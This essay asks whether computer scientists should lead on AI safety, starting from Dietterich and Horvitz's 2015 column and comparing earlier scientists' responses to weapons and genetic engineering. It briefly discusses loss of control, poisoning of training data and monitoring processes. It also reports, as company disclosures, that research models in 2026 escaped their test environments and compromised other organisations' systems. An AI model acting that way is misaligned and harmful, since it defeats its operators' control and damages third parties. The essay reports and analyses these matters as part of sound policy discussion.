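# Should computer scientists lead on the safety and social effects of AI?

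## What does it mean to say that computer scientists should lead on AI safety?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds systems which perceive, learn, reason or make decisions. These systems can do harm if they malfunction, if criminals misuse them, or if their spread puts people out of work. Governments, companies, economists, lawyers and the people who design the systems all have some claim to take charge of studying and reducing that harm. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) argued in *Rise of Concerns about AI* that the computer science community "must take a leadership role in exploring and addressing concerns about ...", by which they meant AI. The leadership claim is the view that computer scientists as a community should take the lead in studying and reducing the risks of AI.

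Thomas Dietterich was a professor at Oregon State University and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI researchers. Eric Horvitz, a former AAAI president, directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, Washington. Their three-page opinion column, which has ten references and no new data, appeared in October 2015 in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. According to Linn's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns, and here's what researchers are doing*, the magazine serves computing professionals in universities and industry. They had published a first version, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), that January on the blog of a body that promotes long-range computing research, during the AAAI's meeting in Austin, Texas.

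### The alarm they answered

In late 2014 several famous people warned that AI might destroy humanity. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that it could "spell the end of the human race". Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told students that "we are summoning the demon". Sir Clive Sinclair, who invented the Spectrum home computer, thought AI would inevitably destroy mankind. The BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* reported these remarks alongside a reply from Horvitz, who acknowledged the worry that people might lose control of certain kinds of intelligence but said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen."

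Dietterich and Horvitz pointed out that most of the alarm came from outside computer science. In a video that Communications of the ACM made to go with the column, Dietterich described how strange this was for people in the field. Outsiders had told them for years that AI would never work because computers were so stupid, and were now telling them that computers were getting too smart. Some of the call for leadership is plainly a wish to bring the subject back to people who understand the technology, and Linn, writing for Microsoft, listed public fear itself among the risks to consider. But the column seems to be more than an exercise in reassurance, because Dietterich and Horvitz also asked their colleagues to work on the scenario they doubted.

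That scenario is loss of control: an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. Dietterich and Horvitz considered two routes to it. One is the "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system designs a more capable successor, which does the same, and so on. They thought this ran counter to what computer scientists understood about computational complexity, the amount of time and memory that solving a problem takes, which limits what any algorithm for learning or reasoning can do. They conceded that nobody had examined the question formally, and that self-design might still bring "significant jumps in competencies". The other route does not require great intelligence. Somebody gives an autonomous system access to equipment that synthesises biological molecules, to a large part of the financial markets, or to weapons, without careful oversight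 or a failsafe.

They concluded that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control "via any pathway", even if they judged the risk very small and far off. But they gave more importance to near-term problems, which they sorted into five classes.

### Five near-term risks

The most obvious risk is bugs. Engineers know how to test the software of autopilots and spacecraft, but a machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, and it is hard to guarantee what it will do in a situation nobody foresaw. In the video, Dietterich contrasted a phone assistant that gives the wrong start time for a film with a surgical robot that kills the patient. As one remedy, the column proposes a separate monitoring process that checks the system's actions against the designer's intentions and steps in or raises an alarm when the two differ.

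Cyberattacks threaten all software, and AI gives attackers new targets. Someone who tampers with the data a system learns from can change how it later behaves without touching the finished program.

The "Sorcerer's Apprentice" risk, named after the tale of a pupil who sets a broom to fetching water and cannot make it stop, is that a machine follows an instruction literally when the person meant something else. For example, a passenger might tell a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car might drive at 125 miles an hour past terrified pedestrians. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted systems that work out what people mean, recognise which requests most people would find unreasonable, and stop to ask when in doubt. They also noted that many stories about runaway superintelligence are versions of this problem. If so, loss of control is closer to the near-term risks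 than the layout of their column suggests, because the car and the superintelligence go wrong in the same way, and research on one should help with the other.

The problem with shared autonomy is the handover from machine to person. Someone who has let a machine do the work for an hour has usually stopped paying close attention, and then has to take over at a critical moment without a good understanding of what is happening. The paper's example is aviation, where investigators have linked accidents to pilots' misunderstandings as they took over from the autopilot. A footnote cites China Airlines Flight 006.

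On the remaining topic, economic effects, Dietterich and Horvitz cited evidence that automation through AI was at least partly responsible for the growing gap between output per person and the median wage, and they asked for a better understanding of how AI affects jobs and the distribution of wealth. They wrote that these questions go beyond computer science into economic policy, and that computer scientists should take them up with colleagues in economics, political science and other disciplines. The narrator of the video, who was not one of the authors, put it more bluntly, calling AI researchers "unqualified to manage" this category of danger. Dietterich had said something similar himself. According to the charity evaluator GiveWell's interview notes, *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he judged economists and sociologists better placed than computer scientists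 to study the labour market.

In the same notes, Dietterich observed that the developers of jet propulsion may not have been the right people to say whether it would break speed records or carry bombs, and that AI researchers may likewise not be especially well suited to questions of AI safety. A year and a half later, as first author of the column, he called on them to lead. The two positions are compatible if leading allows for a good deal of help from other fields, which he said in 2014 would be needed. But read alone, the column's sentence about a leadership role is a stronger claim than he had been willing to make for his colleagues.

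Computer scientists may not be able to leave the economic questions entirely to economists. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, an essay by an economist and a computer scientist, Unger and Narayanan argue that AI research devotes too much effort to replacing workers and too little to systems that work alongside them. They blame both economic incentives and the intellectual culture of computer science. If they are right, a researcher who picks a problem to work on has already influenced who keeps a job, whatever economists find out later. That doesn't mean the researcher understands wages, but it does mean that referring the question to an economist is an incomplete answer.

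The column ends by asking computer scientists to study the whole range of risks through research, meetings and standing projects, such as the AAAI's 2008–2009 panel on the long-term future of AI. It also asks them to keep open a "two-way channel" with the public about the opportunities, concerns, remedies and realities of AI, which means listening as well as explaining.

### Four meanings of "lead"

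"Lead" can mean at least four things here. Computer scientists can lead by researching how AI systems fail and how to prevent it. They can also lead by setting standards for one another, such as a code of ethics or a rule against deploying untested systems, or by warning and informing the public. They would lead in a much stronger sense if they decided what anyone may build or release.

Dietterich and Horvitz clearly wanted computer scientists to lead on research and public communication. They also wanted them to lead on standards, but only conditionally. If study showed a significant risk of losing control of AI, computer scientists would have to develop and adopt safety practices to address it. The column says almost nothing about the power to decide. It comes closest in a sentence about cyberattacks, which says that "we" must be confident in AI systems before "we" put them in charge of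 high-stakes decisions. How much power this would give computer scientists depends on whether "we" means them, their employers or society, which is not obvious.

An episode from Horvitz's later career helps to separate the four. In August 2022 he was studying an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's then-unreleased language model. Horvitz (2024), in *A Moment in Time for AI*, recalls that the model's behaviour made him think it important to bring in experts from other disciplines, and that he had to get permission to share the confidential model with them. In a hypothetical version of this case, a computer scientist might test the model and find a serious hazard, such as practical help with making a biological weapon, then press colleagues to make such tests compulsory for every new model and tell legislators and newspapers the results. The same person could consistently hold that a public authority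 should decide whether to release, delay or scrap the model, because the people who will bear the risk never chose the scientist to weigh it for them, and knowing how likely a model is to do harm is different from having the right to decide how much harm others must accept.

Some computer scientists have taken roughly this position in public. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called for a halt to the training of the most powerful systems. Its signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, a past president of the AAAI. The letter, which EMSNow reprinted as *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, asks whether humanity should develop minds that might replace it, and answers that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". That phrase refers to the heads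 of companies and might not cover a professor without a company, but the reasoning still applies because professors are also unelected.

If computer scientists don't make the decisions about AI safety, someone else has to, and by 2026 American politicians had begun to propose who. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft bill in Congress under which a federal agency would license outside auditors, and the developers of the most advanced models would have to hire them. An aide to one sponsor told the newsletter that the version they planned to introduce would require companies to do whatever the auditors thought necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The auditors would presumably employ computer scientists, who would then help make the decisions, but their authority would come from a public licence and a law that a legislature could change, rather than from knowing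 the most.

### Responsible for what, and who is responsible

The word "responsibility" also has two senses. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable for harm already caused. Forward-looking responsibility means having the task of preventing or repairing harm, whether or not one caused it. A doctor who comes upon a road accident has only forward-looking responsibility, while the driver who ran the red light may have both kinds.

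Bengio, whose early work on neural networks underlies present-day AI, has spoken of himself in both ways. Looking back, he said in a CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier and had concentrated too much on the good side of his work. Looking forward, he described turning his research towards making AI safe, which he now pursues at a nonprofit called LawZero. That task would make sense even if he had nothing to regret, and a student who enters the field this year, with no past work to answer for, can take it on too.

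Dietterich and Horvitz wrote almost entirely in the forward-looking sense, listing work to do and blaming no one. They came closest to naming a harm already under way when they discussed the gap between output and wages, a problem they partly left to other disciplines.

The column refers to computer scientists sometimes as the "computer science research community" and sometimes as the "computer science community", which is a good deal larger. Academics belong to both, and so do researchers at companies, as Horvitz himself did. Software engineers may publish no research, but they build and maintain the systems people use, so a bug or a careless handover between machine and driver is more likely to arise in their work than in a professor's. The term "computing profession" covers all of these groups. It means the people who research, design and build computer systems, taken as a group that could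 share standards and duties.

It is not always clear who belongs to the group. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a short public warning about extinction, sorted its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Horvitz, by then chief scientific officer of Microsoft, was on the first list. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was on the second, as was Mira Murati, who held that post at OpenAI. Sorting by research career has some logic, but the executives on the second list had at least as much say over what their companies built. The claim that computer scientists should lead would leave them out if it covered only people with publications.

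Computer scientists also differ in what they are free to do. A tenured professor can usually publish a worrying result without permission. A researcher inside a company may need permission even to show a model to an outsider, and an engineer may see only one component of the model. When someone says that "computer scientists" should set standards or warn the public, it helps to know which of these people they mean.

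### What the authors said later

Horvitz has returned to the subject several times. In 2017 he stressed that AI's effects demand many kinds of expertise. He called for computer scientists to work with social scientists, psychologists, economists and lawyers, but did not repeat the demand that computer scientists lead. On the longer-term worries, he wanted people who disagreed about superintelligence to talk to each other, with help from engineers who knew software verification, security and failsafe design.

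Both authors signed a letter in 2023 that AAAI published on behalf of 19 of its past, present and incoming presidents. Fourteen of the signatories gave a university as their affiliation, three a company and two neither. The signatories asked for wide participation, with civil society organisations commenting on social effects and governments regulating applications of AI, and they encouraged AI researchers to expand their own work on safety and ethics. The letter did not ask for a pause. Horvitz opposed one outright that spring. Jackson's *Microsoft's chief scientific officer says there's no need for a pause* quotes him as saying that people needed to "jump in, as opposed to pause". So he and Selman, both former AAAI presidents who signed the letter, disagreed about whether to pause.

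In June 2024 Horvitz returned to the language of leadership, writing that AI scientists "must lead at the frontier". He described their duties more fully than in 2015. They should identify developments that matter for society, alert and educate the people affected, set up places for listening and responding, and advise governments. Nearly all of these duties amount to informing people or bringing them together. He offered as a model the Partnership on AI, which was founded in 2016 with him as its first chair and brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. He also wanted "multiple voices in decisions", which is hard to reconcile with computer scientists deciding alone.

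In February 2026 he went further. The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026) reports him telling an audience that the companies which produce AI models eventually become "like electric power companies". The reporter took him to mean that they cannot guarantee safety in every use customers make of their product. The comparison is revealing because he is an executive of one of those companies. An electricity supplier can reasonably decline responsibility for every appliance its customers plug in, but it is still responsible for its own power stations.

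### Judgements that have not lasted

Dietterich and Horvitz wrote in 2015 that researchers had made "surprisingly little progress" towards general intelligence, the broad kind that people have. That was fair when the familiar examples of AI were route planners and phone assistants, but it no longer holds. Bengio told CBS News that progress towards intelligent machines had exceeded his expectations. Dietterich's remarks to GiveWell in 2014 are also dated. He thought that memory limits would keep machines from improving exponentially, and mentioned an assistant that filled its disks after about a week. He also saw much less economic incentive to automate tasks that people already do well, whereas Unger and Narayanan now describe automating nearly all human labour as the dominant programme in Silicon Valley.

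Loss of control has also become a nearer risk. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Those models acted outside the bounds their operators had set, which is half of what loss of control means. The other half, whether the operators could stop them promptly, is a separate question. Holz adds that nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified what happened, so the public evidence rests on the companies' own accounts. Even so, the risk no longer seems "very small and far in the future".

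The intelligence explosion is the harder case. In the 2015 video Dietterich mocked the idea that enough "smartonium" in one place would set off a chain reaction, and said there was no reason to expect a threshold. In 2026 Horvitz and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, published an editorial in the journal *Science*. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* quotes the editorial's statement that AI systems now design and refine AI systems "through recursive cycles that can outpace human understanding". Horvitz, who co-wrote the 2015 column, was describing the first step of the process that the column doubted, though not yet an explosion. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk published by AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan urged his audience to take self-improving AI seriously, but denied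 that any single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Dietterich may therefore still be right to doubt a threshold, but the column overestimated how much time there was.

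## How did earlier scientists take responsibility for what they made?

Computer scientists were asking what they owed the public long before 2015. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked on an automatic anti-aircraft gun during part of the Second World War, and according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*, he developed a prototype. He drew on such problems to develop the theory he called cybernetics, which treats guns, animals and computers as systems that act, measure the result and correct themselves. After the war, a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for one of his wartime papers to help with a guided missile. Wiener refused, and the Atlantic Monthly printed his reply.

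In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) refused a man's request for one of his papers. He argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a scientist could no longer assume that sharing information was innocent. Scholars customarily answered anyone who seriously asked, but he thought this custom had to give way once a scientist became "an arbiter of life and death". He believed that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that spreading knowledge of a weapon made its use practically certain. He admitted that his refusal was a formal protest, since the man could get the paper from the government, which owned it. But he did not expect to publish any more work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

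Wiener disliked official secrecy almost as much as he disliked missiles, and wrote that he would "not accept a censorship in which I do not participate". He wanted scientists themselves to choose what to withhold. But one scientist withholding work rarely stops anything. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in a Trotskyist newspaper, called Wiener's refusal honourable but of limited use, and thought that his critics were less moral than he was but reasoned better.

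Wiener (1948), in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, wrote that scientists who suppressed the new techniques would only leave them to the most irresponsible engineers. He thought the best scientists could do was to help the wider public understand where the work was heading, and to keep their own research in fields far from war, such as physiology.

By 1960 Wiener was worrying about machines that learn. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article in *Science*, discussed a program that played draughts. The program reviewed past games and changed the weight it gave to each feature of a position, such as the number of pieces or their mobility. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand anything such a machine did, but he warned that they might understand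 it too late, because the machine acts faster than they can follow. An off switch would not help if they didn't yet know that anything was wrong.

Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. It bankrupts its owner by making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His more alarming example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation. Wiener concluded that people had to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He illustrated this with the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Dietterich and Horvitz used 55 years later to name one of the AI risks they described.

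Wiener was less definite about what a scientist should do. He wrote that science develops over generations and that an individual sees only a small part of it, but that scientists must still use "the full strength of our imagination" to work out where new powers may lead. This duty to look ahead is much less demanding than refusing to publish, and Wiener did not propose a body to carry it out.

### Weizenbaum and the things computers should not do

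Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, an early chatbot, in 1966. One version, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) recounts how colleagues who should have known better asked to be alone with the program to confide in it, and how psychiatrists proposed using such programs on patients. Weizenbaum was appalled, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a book about what people should and should not hand over to computers.

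Weizenbaum argued that "there are some human functions for which computers ought not to be substituted", while much of the criticism of AI at the time concerned what computers would never be able to do. He set no limit on how intelligent computers might become, but he thought their intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns because they would not have lived as human beings among other human beings. He thought computers should not replace people in psychotherapy, however well a program performed.

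According to Stephen Downes's summary, Weizenbaum said computer scientists should refuse projects that would disgust any civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, and projects with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee, such as automatic speech recognition. Downes agrees that people should debate the ethics of science but finds these two tests a weak basis for doing so. The speech recognition example supports his view. Weizenbaum expected governments to use it for eavesdropping, which was a reasonable fear, but people who cannot type or hear now rely on it. A test that would have forbidden it needs some way to weigh the benefits, and disgust is an even less useful test because different things disgust different people.

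Weizenbaum's book divided his field. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote a hostile review. In a draft, McCarthy (1976) said the book used computers to support the view that the scientific picture of the world is morally wrong, and complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them. The historian Philipp Sarasin (2022), rereading the book more than forty years later, also found it sweeping and contradictory, and even backward-looking.

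Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, protested that McCarthy had attributed his arguments to "new left" politics instead of answering them. He took McCarthy to be asking what could be wrong with a therapy program that cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that a patient treated by a machine may learn to see himself as an object. He also wrote, "I don't believe people need 'expert' guidance on moral questions." So although he wanted computer scientists to refuse some work, he would probably have resisted the idea that they should lead everyone else on its ethics.

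Weizenbaum's later advice to colleagues was plainer. *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason* (Fuchs-Kittowski, 2023), a memoir by a German computer scientist who knew him, records the minimal rule he proposed at a 1979 conference: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do." In his 1986 address "Not Without Us" he applied this to the arms race. He argued that modern weapons depended on computers, so the arms race could not continue without the willing help of computer professionals, who therefore had a duty to ask what their work would be used for. This argument is stronger than Wiener's because it concerns what the whole profession could do together. But computer professionals would have this power only if nearly all of them refused to help, and Weizenbaum had no way to bring that about.

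### Parnas and the missile shield

David Parnas, a leading researcher in software engineering, did not object to military work. He held a security clearance and had advised the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972. In 1985 the Pentagon appointed him to an advisory panel on the computing needed for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985) reported that the Pentagon paid the panel's nine members $1,000 a day. Parnas resigned on 28 June, enclosing eight short essays explaining why the software could never be trustworthy.

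Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, began by explaining why software is harder to test than other engineered products. In a bridge or an amplifier, a small change in the load or the signal produces a small change in the result, so an engineer who tests a few cases can be fairly confident about those in between. But a program can be in an enormous number of states, and one that works correctly in a million of them may fail in the next. Computer chips also have many states, but they consist of many copies of a few small circuits, which engineers can test exhaustively. Programs lack this repetition, and in practice they become reliable because people use them, find the bugs and fix them.

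The programmers of a missile shield would not know what the enemy's warheads and decoys looked like until the attack came, and nobody could test the system under realistic conditions beforehand. The war would be over too quickly for anyone to repair the program, and part of the network might already have been destroyed. The system would also be the largest software project anyone had attempted. *Star Wars*, a chapter on the professional responsibility of computer scientists, quotes an estimate from a 1985 news report in *Science* that it would need up to 100 million lines of error-free code. Parnas considered the usual proposed solutions, including AI and mathematical proofs of correctness, and expected none of them to make such a system reliable.

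Parnas insisted that these conclusions were not political, but he was still accused of politics. McCarthy, who had accused Weizenbaum of new-left politics nine years earlier, now wrote that several scientists who had called the software impossible were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI (McCarthy, 1985). In *Computing for SDI*, notes from the same summer, McCarthy (1985) disputed the claim by Parnas and others that nobody could debug the system, and denied that any law of computer science makes even the most complex program impossible to verify. He was right that there is no such law. But verifying a program means showing that it matches a description of what it should do, and Parnas had argued that nobody could write that description without knowing what the enemy would send.

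Other members of the panel thought Parnas had been hasty. *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that they saw their job as exploring such problems and trying to solve them. The panel later reported that the software was feasible if designers gave up tight central control and let parts of the system work independently. Parnas took his case to Congress, where he told a committee that the country could not have confidence that the software would ever work (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*).

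Parnas (1988) later explained the ethical side of his decision in *SDI*. He wrote that professionals answer for their own actions and do not let an employer make their moral decisions. They must put some effort into deciding whether a task benefits society, and they must solve the real problem rather than merely please whoever is paying. Parnas wrote that other scientists had not disputed his technical conclusions but wanted to keep the programme because the money would advance computer science. He thought experts were violating these duties by taking money for a shield that they did not believe would work.

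Parnas explained a technical objection to SDI to the public in a form that non-specialists could follow. He did not stop the program. Congress kept funding it, and the end of the Cold War probably did more than his essays to shrink it. Lecturers have also taught the dispute to first-year and final-year students, using a course module that Bowyer (2002) describes. Of the three computer scientists, Parnas relied most on his specialist knowledge, and his case comes closest to the kind of leadership that Dietterich and Horvitz wanted.

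### A campaign group and an expert panel

Parnas had allies in Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). It began in 1981 as an email list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where Severo Ornstein, Laura Gould and others were alarmed about computers and nuclear war. Fuchs-Kittowski also credits Weizenbaum and the AI researcher Terry Winograd with founding it, and Weizenbaum and Christiane Floyd with founding its German counterpart. CPSR gave its Norbert Wiener Award to Parnas in 1987 and to Weizenbaum in 1988.

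After the Cold War, CPSR turned to privacy and civil liberties. It campaigned against the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the early 1990s whose keys the US government would have held, and its Washington office grew into a separate organisation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Members left CPSR in later years, and it dissolved in 2013, by which time specialised organisations had taken over much of its work. The timing was unlucky, because neural networks had just begun to outperform other methods and American computer scientists would soon need a place to debate AI.

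By then the AAAI, the field's official body, had taken up the subject in a very different spirit. In 2008 its president, Horvitz, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman. Nearly all of its two dozen or so members were AI researchers. The members included Dietterich, Barbara Grosz, Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. They split into groups on the pace of progress and loss of control, on nearer-term disruptions, and on ethical and legal questions. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

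The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. It still recommended research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, so that they would produce fewer surprises. It also wanted researchers to reassure the public by explaining why they thought the radical outcomes were unlikely. The panel's experts were assessing the danger of their own field. They may have been right on the evidence of 2009, but none of them had much reason to argue that the danger was greater.

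The panel led to more study but not to any rules. In 2014 Horvitz and his wife endowed the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University. The study commissions a report on the state of the field every few years.

### What the atomic scientists achieved

Horvitz chose Asilomar because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on rules for genetic engineering. Computer scientists have often looked to other sciences in this way. Weizenbaum predicted at a 1965 symposium that "computer people" would one day publish a bulletin with a clock at five minutes to twelve, as the atomic scientists already did. Baum (2016), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, observed that computer science has less of a tradition of engaging with policy than nuclear engineering or biotechnology. He blamed libertarian attitudes in the technology industry and the high salaries that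 keep experts out of government.

Atomic scientists first tried secrecy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In early 1939, after chemists in Berlin had split uranium, he asked colleagues in New York and Paris not to publish how many neutrons each split releases, which would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris did not and published that spring. Within days of the group's April paper, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about the prospect of a new explosive.

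Physicists in America did better from 1940, when they set up a voluntary committee to hold back sensitive papers. Szilard and Fermi withheld their finding that pure graphite works well in a reactor, and German physicists, who had tested impure graphite, turned to heavy water, which was scarce. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had vanished from the journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

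Later efforts were about the use of the bomb. In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on a city. Their report warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. Five days later four senior physicists who advised the government, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military questions the bomb raised. Franck's group foresaw the arms race but had no power over the decision, and the scientists advising the government disagreed with them.

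They had more success with Congress. A 1945 bill, which the army supported, would have given military officers a large role in running atomic energy and set severe penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists from the project formed a federation and lobbied against it in Washington. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge instead. This is perhaps the clearest case of scientists changing a law about their own invention, but they achieved less than they had hoped. The Act kept strict secrecy, the civilian commission built thousands of bombs, and the attempt at the United Nations to put atomic energy under international control failed.

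Physicists never agreed on how much responsibility they bore for the results of their work. In *Physics in the Contemporary World*, Oppenheimer (1948) wrote that physicists had "known sin". In the same issue of the magazine, the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman denied that scientists had any special responsibility for how others used their discoveries.

Szilard, meanwhile, kept trying to reach the Soviet side, and in 1947 he asked the US attorney general for permission to write to Stalin. Ten years later scientists gained a more regular channel, the Pugwash conferences, named after the Nova Scotian village where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in 1957. A leading organiser was Joseph Rotblat, who had left the bomb project in 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb. At Pugwash scientists could discuss questions such as how to detect an underground test without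 committing their governments to anything. Historians generally give the conferences some credit for the partial test ban treaty of 1963, but how much they deserve is hard to say, because governments negotiated the treaty and the Soviet delegates had little freedom to contradict theirs. Parnas, who had started from purely technical objections to one weapon, was deputy chairman of the Canadian Pugwash group from 1991 to 1993.

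### Asilomar and the rules for genetic engineering

Biologists acted earlier, before anyone was harmed. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment when colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

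In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into bacteria. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American biomedical research, to draw up guidelines. As far as anyone knows, scientists respected the pause.

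About 140 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how to end a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Most were molecular biologists, but a few lawyers and a group of journalists also attended. They decided to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms with airlocks and filtered air. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Work with genes from a dangerous virus would need far more of both than work with harmless DNA. They put off some experiments entirely. In June 1976 the NIH turned the scheme into guidelines, with four levels of physical containment, and made compliance a condition of its grants.

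This worked well as safety policy. Research resumed, and nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA. The NIH relaxed the rules from the late 1970s as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared. Some biologists, including James Watson, came to think the alarm had been a mistake, but they could say so with confidence only because others had gathered the evidence under containment.

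The more lasting criticism is that the organisers kept the agenda to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the genetic modification of people, on the grounds that the meeting could not settle everything in a few days. Yet those were the questions that molecular biologists had least claim to decide. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, then held its own hearings on research at Harvard and MIT, and appointed a board of non-specialist residents. The board heard months of testimony and in early 1977 let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions. This weakens the argument that lay people could not have coped with the subject at Asilomar.

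In February 2025, fifty years after the original conference, some 300 people met at Asilomar to reconsider it. The organisers invited social scientists, ethicists and others whom the first meeting had mostly left out. Participants discussed biological weapons, the use of AI in biology and the release of engineered organisms outside laboratories. Several scholars of science policy objected to using the 1975 conference as a model, because that model lets scientists define a problem as technical before anyone else has a say. Their objection has some force as an argument for letting other people help set the agenda, but biologists would still have had to write the containment rules.

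A newer warning from biology comes even closer to a refusal. Many of life's molecules can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, and living things on Earth build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against "mirror life", bacteria made entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and the viruses that normally infect bacteria could not attack them, so they might spread through people, animals and plants. The group judged that creating one was at least a decade away. It recommended that scientists not try and that funders not pay for it, but it left scientists free to make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. The warning carries weight because some of the signatories were giving up their own work towards mirror cells.

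### How closely AI resembles these cases

Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable AI models, probably fewer than the number of organisations that could splice genes in 1975, so the number of actors is less of a difference than it may appear. But one exception can be enough to defeat an agreement, as Szilard found when a single laboratory in Paris went ahead. AI is also easier to copy than a bomb. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers the model has learned), anyone with suitable computers can run it, and no later agreement among developers can withdraw it.

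Funding is a bigger obstacle to applying the Asilomar scheme to AI. The scheme could be enforced because the NIH could withhold money from laboratories that ignored it. No comparable public body pays for the largest AI models, which companies finance from investment and sales. The NIH's 1976 guidelines did not bind private companies, and Congress considered several bills to extend them to companies but passed none. So biology offers no tested way to control an industry through research grants. AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017 and agreed on a list of principles, but they had no funder to enforce them.

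Some biologists already had commercial interests in the 1970s. Stanford applied for a patent on the recombinant DNA technique in 1974, and Herbert Boyer, who co-invented it and signed the moratorium letter, co-founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines appeared. But no products were on sale yet, and a biologist who paused lost some time and perhaps priority for a discovery. Mirror life is even easier to give up, since hardly anyone stands to earn much from a mirror bacterium. An AI company that pauses, however, may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. It is encouraging that scientists can restrain themselves when they have little to lose, but these pauses are weak evidence that AI developers would do so with more at stake.

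The greatest difficulty is recognising a dangerous experiment beforehand. At Asilomar, biologists could sort experiments by their ingredients, because they could reasonably assume that genes from a tumour virus were riskier than genes from a harmless one. Developers of general AI models can't sort their training this way. The same training may make a model better at finding software flaws for both defenders and thieves, and developers often learn what a model can do only by testing the finished product, as Horvitz did with GPT-4. AI is also harder to contain. Biologists could weaken their bacteria without spoiling the research, but companies want AI systems that can act in the outside world. The research models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during work that was supposed to be contained.

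Some steps can still be recognised in advance, such as the unsupervised link between an AI system and a molecule synthesiser that worried Dietterich and Horvitz. A rule against that would closely resemble the rules of 1976, because it would apply to a particular machine in a particular laboratory, and an inspector could check whether anyone had connected it.

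## Why should the duty fall on computer scientists?

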